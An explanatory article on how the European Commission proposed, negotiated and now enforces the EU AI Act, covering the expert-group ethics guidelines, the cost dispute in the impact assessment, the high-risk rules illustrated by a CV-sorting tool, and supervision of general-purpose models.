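# The European Commission as author and enforcer of EU rules on artificial intelligence

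## How did the European Commission come to propose a law on AI?

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU), which has 27 member countries. It drafts almost all EU laws and enforces some of them itself. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applicants, and puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Since August 2026 the Commission has enforced the rules on general-purpose models directly.

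Under the EU treaties, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, can ask for a proposal but cannot table their own. They can amend or reject the Commission's proposal, and it becomes law when both agree on the same text. The Commission therefore chooses when to propose a law, and it sets the legal form and scope of the draft from which negotiations start.

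Each member country sends one commissioner. The departments below the commissioners are called directorates-general, and AI belongs to the one for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, known as DG CONNECT. Margrethe Vestager of Denmark oversaw digital policy from 2019 to 2024, while Thierry Breton of France, the internal market commissioner until September 2024, was in charge of DG CONNECT. Henna Virkkunen of Finland has held the portfolio since December 2024. The contact for the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) was a DG CONNECT unit for "Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Excellence". The unit's name suggests that the department first saw AI as an industry to promote.

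### Investment first

The Commission set out its first AI strategy in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* on 25 April 2018. According to Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence*, the strategy aimed to raise public and private investment, prepare for social and economic change, and introduce a suitable ethical and legal framework. The Commission admitted that the EU lagged behind China and the United States, and set an investment target of €20 billion by 2020. Technology firms and trade unions received the plan fairly well.

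In December 2018 the Commission and the member states followed with a Coordinated Plan on AI. According to the Commission, the plan built on a declaration that all member states and Norway had signed earlier that year. EUbusiness reported that the target was at least €20 billion of public and private money by the end of 2020, then more than €20 billion a year over the following decade. The Commission's own share was €1.5 billion by 2020, 70 percent more than in 2014–2017. The rest had to come from governments and companies, which the Commission could encourage to invest but could not compel.

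The European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU's external auditor, later examined the results. The EU reached the €20 billion target for 2018–2020, as Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments* noted. Over the same years, however, its investment gap with the United States more than doubled, to over €10 billion. The auditors found that the Commission's coordination with member states had had only "limited effects" because it lacked the necessary governance tools and information. The Commission had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed, nobody had settled what each country would contribute, and the targets had not changed since 2018.

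In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) cited 23 national AI strategies and more than €3 billion of EU funding in calls for proposals in 2021–2022, above its plan of €1 billion a year. These figures answer a charge of underspending better than they answer the auditors' main complaint, that public money had not attracted much private money. The Commission conceded that direct co-financing was marginal, since the EU paid the full cost of most projects, but said that industry had invested indirectly. The Commission depended on others for investment in a way that it did not for lawmaking, which may partly explain why the legal side of the 2018 strategy went further.

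### The expert group and its guidelines

The ethical side began in June 2018, when the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members from business, universities and civil society. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, after revising a draft in the light of more than 500 submissions. They contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
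- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

None of this was legally binding. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist, ALTAI, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Separate policy and investment recommendations from June 2019 were addressed to governments and the EU.

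One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guidelines a case of ethical white-washing in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the same week as the guidelines. He objected to the group's make-up, with four ethicists among 52 members and a heavy industry presence. He also objected to how the group had handled "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He had worked for months on a list of them, which included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and industry members then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. In slides shown at the European Parliament in March, Metzinger (2019) had already complained that the guidelines were "strongly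 industry-dominated" and had "no real normative substance" in their concrete recommendations.

In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment. He had helped Metzinger with draft passages that the group did not use. Metzinger's own verdict was mixed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him calling the text a compromise he was "not proud" of and also "the best in the world on the subject".

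Metzinger's criticism of the 2019 guidelines holds up, because they forbade nothing. But he also used "ethics washing" in a broader sense. He told university leaders, in remarks reported by Times Higher Education, that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. That claim has held up less well in Brussels, where the delay was short. The expert group's own recommendations of June 2019 called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the Commission proposed binding law less than two years later.

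The proposal adopted the red lines only in part. It banned social scoring by public authorities. It excluded purely military AI, so it did not cover autonomous weapons. It did not ban AI beyond human control and only required human oversight for high-risk systems. Three months after the proposal, Metzinger himself called the basic European idea exactly right in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021).

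### Why voluntary ethics gave way to product-safety law

The political push came from Ursula von der Leyen, who promised in July 2019, as candidate for Commission president, to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office that December, and on 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for discussion, rather than a proposed law. It promised an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning research and investment, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning legal requirements for risky applications. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the expert group described disappointment among many members and argued that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

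The White Paper opened a public consultation that drew more than 1,200 replies. (The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which reports the results, gives the number as 1,215 in one place and 1,250 in another.) Most respondents wanted something done. Among small and medium-sized firms, 16 percent thought existing law was sufficient, 37 percent saw gaps in it and 40 percent saw a need for new legislation. Only 2 percent of academic and research institutions thought existing law was sufficient, and almost no civil society organisations did. Among all respondents who held that view, the share of large companies and business associations was about twice their share of the whole sample. Respondents to such consultations select themselves, so the percentages don't measure public opinion, but they did show the Commission that much of business would not oppose a law in principle.

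Other EU institutions were also asking for a law on AI. In October 2020 the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet, called for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and the European Parliament recommended legislation on AI ethics.

The Commission's own case against relying on voluntary commitments was partly economic. It argued that firms could ignore a code, that the public would then press national governments to act, and that 27 different sets of rules would fragment the single market. It also thought that distrust could hurt sales. In June 2020, after complaints that facial recognition discriminated, IBM stopped selling it, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Only months earlier, a forecaster had predicted that the market would grow by 14.5 percent a year.

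Product-safety law was the obvious model. The EU already required makers of machinery, toys and medical devices to show that a product met set requirements before they sold it, and authorities checked products on the market afterwards. These rules left gaps for AI. Outside medicine, they did not cover stand-alone software or software that users load onto a device after buying it. They were also designed for products that stay much the same after sale, unlike AI systems that go on learning. A product-safety approach also suited the EU treaties, which let the EU harmonise national rules for the single market but give it no general power to legislate on ethics.

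The Commission derived five legal requirements from the expert group's seven, covering data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. It included non-discrimination in the data rules and accountability in the documentation rules. It left out environmental and social well-being, which it considered too vague for a legal act.

### The impact assessment and the quarrel over costs

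Before the Commission proposes a major law, its staff must compare the alternatives and estimate their effects. An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews this assessment, and in December 2020 it rejected the first draft of the one on AI. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists the reasons. The staff had concentrated on the legal form of each option and said too little about its content. They had not justified their choice of four banned practices or their list of high-risk systems, and had not explained clearly how the law would fit with planned rules on liability. The Board also could not tell whether the fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market.

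The final version compared five options.

| Option | Content | Estimated yearly compliance cost by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion, depending on uptake |
| 2 | Separate rules for each sector or problem | No estimate possible |
| 3 | One law with binding rules for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million |
| 3+ | Option 3 plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | As option 3, plus voluntary costs up to a total of €3 billion |
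| 4 | One law with binding rules for all AI | About €3 billion |

The European Commission chose option 3+. It judged that a label would miss many of the riskiest systems, since their makers would not have to apply for it, and that sectoral rules would come late and might contradict each other. Covering all AI would protect people best, but would burden many harmless applications for little gain.

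The Commission based its cost figures on a study by the think tank CEPS with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study priced the working time that each requirement would take for an average AI system, one that costs €170,000 to develop. The estimates were €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, and €7,764 for human oversight. The Commission excluded the two largest amounts, reasoning that a competent developer makes sure its product works anyway and that oversight is a running cost for whoever uses the system. The other three total €10,780. After allowing for what firms would do anyway, the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body has to check it.

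To scale its cost estimate from one system to the whole economy, the Commission assumed that compliance would equal 4 to 5 percent of development cost. It applied that rate to a forecast of €65 billion of AI investment in 2025, which gave roughly €3 billion if the law covered every system. It then assumed that no more than 5 to 15 percent of applications would count as high-risk. This share was little better than a guess, as the Commission's only reason for it was that high-risk status would be exceptional. The CEPS study had assumed 10 percent and warned that the true proportion was unknown. The German MEP Axel Voss (2022) later quoted that warning in his criticism of the assessment.

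The European Commission's review board approved the revised draft in March 2021 but still had doubts about the costs. It wrote that the staff had neither clearly justified the figures nor given their sources, and asked where and why the figures differed from the supporting study. The summary tables attached to the opinion give numbers for the costs but list every benefit as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable".

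That summer the Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry think tank in the United States, published a much higher estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, by its analyst Benjamin Mueller. He also put the cost to a small firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused its study. Its researchers suspected that he had taken their maximum cost of 17 percent, for a firm that meets none of the requirements beforehand, and applied it to all AI investment in the EU.

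The arithmetic supports them. The higher of the two market forecasts in the impact assessment totals €182 billion for 2021–2025, and 17 percent of that is €30.9 billion. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, the figure drops to about €3 billion over five years, without accounting for what firms already do.

Mueller's figure for small firms is harder to dismiss. It appears to combine two numbers from the CEPS study, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. The law requires every provider of high-risk AI to have such a system, which consists of documented procedures for controlling how the company designs and tests its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such a system, and counting it would be "misleading". That is plausible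 for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software. For a firm starting from nothing, even the lower CEPS estimate of €193,000 is about thirty times the Commission's figure per system. CEPS called these costs relevant for small firms, but noted that a company pays for the set-up only once and can use the system for later products.

The larger figure, €31 billion, was still in use after the rebuttal. In March 2026, while Parliament and Council were negotiating amendments to the AI Act, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, used it in the title of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, in which she argued for postponing the Act's deadlines. She cited the Commission's 2021 study for the cost to a small manufacturer.

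## What did the Commission design, and what did Parliament and Council change?

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted uses of AI into four tiers. The top tier was a short list of banned practices. The second covered high-risk systems, which companies could sell only if the systems met set requirements. In the third, companies had to make clear that their chatbots were machines, and anyone who used emotion-recognition software or published a realistic AI-made video had to disclose it. All other AI was subject to no new obligations, though companies could adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

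Two of the four bans covered systems that manipulate people, either by influencing them below the level of consciousness or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm was likely. The third banned social scoring by public authorities where the score led to unfair treatment. The fourth barred the police from using facial recognition and similar techniques to identify people in public places in real time. It had three exceptions: searching for victims such as missing children, averting a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and pursuing suspects of crimes with a maximum sentence of three years or more.

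The bans on manipulation looked narrow from the start. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) repeated two examples from a Commission official: an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel longer than is safe, and a talking doll that draws a child into dangerous games. They thought these bordered on fantasy. They argued that real manipulation often does its harm gradually, and that few sellers would admit to intending it.

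A system could be high-risk in two ways. It could be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already required an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. Or its intended use could appear on a list covering eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within these areas, unless Parliament or Council objected, but not new areas. The list depended more on purpose than on technique, so the same ranking algorithm would be high-risk if used to sort job applicants but unregulated if used to sort films.

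### A CV-sorting tool, step by step

The European Commission put recruitment on the list of high-risk uses because software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates can affect people's livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or disabled people. The Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on its website, still gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI.

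Parliament and Council later added an exemption for listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks. Software that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a tool that ranks candidates does not, because it profiles them and the exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

Under the proposal, the provider had to take these steps before the first sale:

1. Identify the foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test the tool against measures fixed in advance.
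2. Check that the training data are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. To detect bias, the provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary.
3. Write the technical documentation and make the tool keep automatic logs.
4. Write instructions that tell the employer how accurate the tool is, what risks it carries and how it performs for different groups.
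5. Design the tool so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it.
6. Set up a quality management system.
7. Carry out the conformity assessment, which means checking that all of this meets the law, then sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and register the tool in a public EU database.

The CE mark, which toys and lifts also carry, lets the product circulate throughout the EU. The final Act kept these steps but softened them somewhat. For example, data need to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

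Nobody outside the company checks the tool before it goes on sale. After that, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market. The authority can demand the documentation, order the provider to withdraw the tool and impose fines.

The employer, called the "user" in the proposal and the "deployer" in the final Act, had fewer duties. It had to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data, keep any logs it controlled, and stop using the tool and alert the provider if something went seriously wrong. An employer that substantially modified the tool took on the provider's duties, and one that built its own was both provider and user.

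Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw a gap in this rule, because an employer owed little human oversight if the provider's instructions asked for little. A leaked draft from January 2021 had been stricter. It required that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard its output without fear of negative consequences, and that users follow the measures the provider specified for this.

The final Act closes much of the gap. Employers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and keep logs for at least six months. They must also inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them. The AI Omnibus of summer 2026 postponed the high-risk rules.

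### Harmonised standards

A requirement such as "representative" data is hard to apply without knowing how many applicants over 50 a training set needs, or which statistical tests show that the tool treats them fairly. EU product law leaves such questions to technical standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write these standards. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

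A provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that its tool meets the requirements covered by the standard unless they can show otherwise. A provider can ignore the standard and interpret the law itself, but following the standard is cheaper and safer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore thought that the real rule-making would take place in the standards bodies, which the proposal did not name.

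They objected that consumer groups lack the money and expertise to take part, that Parliament cannot veto a standard, and that the texts usually cost a few hundred euros each. They also saw a constitutional risk. If courts came to treat the standards bodies as rule-makers, the arrangement might count as an unlawful transfer of the Commission's powers to private organisations.

These objections are stronger for a CV-sorting tool than for a trampoline. Engineers can measure how much weight a trampoline bears, and few people will dispute how much is enough. But engineers have no special authority to decide how large a gap between men's and women's chances of being shortlisted is acceptable, because that is a question about equality. The final Act calls for balanced representation in standards work but leaves the drafting with the same bodies, whose standards have since come late. The Act also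 keeps the proposal's option for the Commission to write "common specifications" itself.

### Should companies check themselves?

Legal scholars linked to the University of Birmingham welcomed binding rules but criticised how much the Commission had left to providers (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021, *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*). Providers would even judge which remaining risks to people's fundamental rights were acceptable. The scholars feared a "façade of legal protection" that amounted to little more than self-regulation.

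Their main example was the French company PIP, which sold more than 400,000 breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone under the CE mark. The case is good evidence that a CE mark can mean little. But it only weakly supports their argument that adding an outside assessor would fix the problem, because implants of this kind already needed approval from a notified body, an outside firm that governments authorise to assess products, and the fraud still went undetected for years.

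The European Commission defended self-assessment on the grounds that the sector was changing fast and few people yet knew how to audit AI. It also had support from its consultation, in which more than half of respondents with a view on enforcement wanted self-assessment before sale combined with official checks afterwards. Business associations were especially keen on this combination. Before the proposal, the technology industry association CCIA had written to the Commission asking for a narrow definition of high-risk AI and urging caution over conformity assessment.

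The shortage of auditors was a fair reason in 2021 to start with self-assessment and add outside checks as expertise grew, but the proposal did the opposite. Among the listed systems, only those for remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor, and even their providers could check themselves once harmonised standards existed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that notified bodies for the AI Act might therefore never be needed, despite the many pages the proposal devoted to them. Parliament and Council kept this design.

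Because AI systems undergo so little checking before sale, the rules depend heavily on the authorities that enforce them. The Commission estimated that enforcement would take between 1 and 25 full-time staff per member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU. They would have to cover everything from hiring software to police databases. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the estimate dangerously optimistic and noted that the larger data protection authorities each had hundreds of staff.

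There is still a good case for the product-safety model. The main alternative, used for medicines, has a public authority examine every product before sale, which would be slow and expensive for software that changes every few weeks. Laws that rely on complaints have a different weakness, because a rejected job applicant seldom knows that software ranked her low, let alone why, and so is unlikely to complain. A duty to test the tool before sale does not depend on her finding out, and correcting a bias once helps applicants at every employer that uses the product. All this assumes that companies take the duty seriously, and some will not do so without credible checks.

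### Missing rights and leaky bans

The proposal regulated providers and users but gave no rights to the people affected. A rejected applicant could not complain to the market surveillance authority, as she could to a data protection authority, and had no right to an explanation. *Draft AI Act*, a response to the proposal by the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, called for stronger enforcement and more attention to affected communities.

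Civil society groups objected most strongly to the biometric rules. More than 60 organisations jointly ran the Reclaim Your Face campaign, and the EU's data protection authorities wanted a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces. The Commission's proposed ban covered only live identification by police, so officers could still run footage of a demonstration through facial recognition the next day. It also left out software that sorts people by ethnicity or claims to read their emotions. Fair Trials, a criminal justice campaign group, asked in its *EU Commission 'AI Act' Consultation* for a ban on police and courts using AI to predict or profile.

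Parliament and Council met a good number of these objections, at least in part.

| Objection to the 2021 proposal | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Affected people cannot complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority |
| They have no right to an explanation | They can demand one if a listed high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly harms them |
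| The social scoring ban covers only public authorities | It covers companies too |
| The manipulation bans require intent and harm to an individual | The effect is enough and harm to groups counts, but the harm must be significant |
| Emotion recognition needs only disclosure | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and high-risk elsewhere |
| Police can use AI to predict who will offend | Banned if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
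| Police can identify people in recorded footage | Still allowed, but a court or other authority must normally approve it |
| Live identification has broad exceptions | The exceptions remain, with a shorter list of crimes and more safeguards |

The new right to complain is weaker than its model in data protection law, which requires the authority to investigate complaints and report back, and lets people take the authority to court if it does not. The AI Act only requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work.

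Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban live identification without exceptions, but national governments insisted on restoring them. The exceptions leave unanswered one argument by Smuha and colleagues, that even rare, authorised searches require permanently installed cameras and software, and that people who cannot tell whether the system is running may stay away from demonstrations.

### General-purpose models enter the text

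The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models. It classified systems by their intended purpose, but a model that can write poems, computer code and job advertisements has no single purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrated this problem in 2021 with GPT-3, a text generator made by the American company OpenAI. They asked who would have to make sure readers knew a machine had written the text if someone used GPT-3 to write Twitter posts. They also asked, half in jest, whether GPT-3 should end every output with "#bot".

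The Council was the first to take up general-purpose AI systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed that these systems should not fall under the Act in their own right. France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed that position. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a common position that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. It left the details to the Commission.

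In June 2023, Parliament adopted a position that created a separate category of "foundation models". Their providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material.

OpenAI had meanwhile been lobbying EU officials. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that *Time* magazine had obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. By the Commission's record, they worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In a seven-page paper sent to Commission and Council officials that September, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company also opposed an amendment that would have made AI high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and asked for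 room for minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions.

Parliament's text of June 2023 matched these requests closely. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, no longer contained the amendment, and included an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

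That description is accurate, but the documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had argued for much the same. The disputed amendment came from Parliament's own lead negotiators, whereas the paper went to the Commission and the Council. OpenAI said it had written at the request of policymakers. A match between a request and a result also proves little by itself. *How to Make Sure the EU AI Act Delivers on Its Promise*, by Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, likewise found several of Mozilla's own ideas in the Commission's 2021 draft. The records do establish that OpenAI had access to the officials and asked for lighter rules in private while its chief executive called for regulation in public.

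### The dispute of November 2023

Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text in trilogues, closed meetings that began in June 2023. By October the negotiators were leaning towards stricter duties for the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then objected, and in a joint paper in November they proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the law should cover uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Two European developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had also opposed binding rules for models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

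The CV-sorting tool shows the weakness of the three governments' position. Many such tools now run on a large model that another company has trained. The seller is responsible for the tool's biases but cannot inspect the model's training data or correct the model itself. If only uses are regulated, the duties fall on the company least able to fulfil them. However, the governments were right that detailed requirements for a technology only a few years old could soon be out of date.

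The Commission circulated a compromise in the second half of November. Under it, providers of all general-purpose models would have to document them and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, would also have to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. Codes of practice would fill in the details. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but as a way of complying with binding duties. There are no public minutes of trilogues, so outsiders know about the Commission's part mainly from leaked drafts and cannot tell how much of the compromise was its own idea.

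The final round opened on 6 December. The negotiators largely settled the rules for models in a first session of about 22 hours, then turned to police use of biometrics, and announced a deal late on 8 December. The deal followed the two-tier scheme and gave the Commission the power to enforce the rules on models. The 2021 proposal had no such rules and left enforcement to national authorities. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council did so in May.

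## How does the Commission supervise the most capable AI models?

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The AI Office, which the Commission created in January 2024 as part of DG CONNECT, is responsible for enforcement. The Office has no separate legal identity, and references to it in the AI Act mean the Commission. A company contacted by the AI Office is therefore dealing with the institution that drafted the Act and would decide on any fine.

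### Two levels of duty

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and give the AI Office this documentation on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, so that the seller of a CV-sorting tool, for instance, can meet its own obligations. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data. They must also publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

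Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, according to *Article 55*, part of a guide to the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

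The basic duties mostly concern information that other people need. The additional duties are more demanding because the provider must assess how dangerous its own product is and act on that assessment.

### Which models count

The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a model becomes "general-purpose", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, do not qualify even above that threshold.

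The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk, which is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 operations. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 operations, and training one with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^25.

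According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

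The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of users. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. But it has become a weaker guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer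 than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A model can stay under 10^26 and still be far above 10^25, so this is not evidence that a leading model has escaped the EU rules. It is a reason against raising the threshold tenfold, which would exclude most of those Claude models. It also means the Commission cannot rely on outsiders' estimates and depends on providers to report their compute honestly.

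A fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models below it, while older models above it fall far behind the frontier. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, and providers can object to the classification of models above it, but only case by case. The Commission must update the threshold when the state of the art requires it, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The July 2026 version of the Act still set it at 10^25.

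### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are short and general, so the AI Office organised the drafting of a Code of Practice to spell them out, starting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the work as chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment. After three drafts, the final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

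The transparency chapter is mostly a form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, providers commit to respect websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and give rights holders a way to complain.

The safety and security chapter is much longer and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories must write a framework that states in advance which levels of risk they will accept. Before releasing a model, they must send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, usually with an evaluation by independent external evaluators. The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

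Civil society groups complained about unequal access to the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on them. Several MEPs who had negotiated the Act objected when a draft made it optional to assess some risks, including discrimination. The final text requires providers always to assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation) and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Organisations of authors, performers and publishers said the final text did not protect their members' work.

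Industry had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

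Meta was right that the code contains details missing from the Act, such as the reporting deadlines. But the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it can show in another way that it complies with the Act. However, Christoph (2026) pointed out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other companies can expect more frequent and detailed requests for information.

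### From a question to a fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to force providers to cooperate. Its powers escalate:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access, if necessary to the source code.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk.
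4. It can require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the last two steps, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

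The Commission can fine a provider at every stage of supervision. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine if the provider breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

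A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million, or 37.5 percent of its turnover. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion and, by Christoph's estimate, more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elsewhere the Act protects small firms by applying the lower of two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule, so a start-up's main protection is that fines must be proportionate.

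Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The detailed procedure, including access to the case file and time limits for bringing a case, has been in force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

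### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, noted in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

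The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered security, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission separately approached providers that had not published a summary of their training data, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

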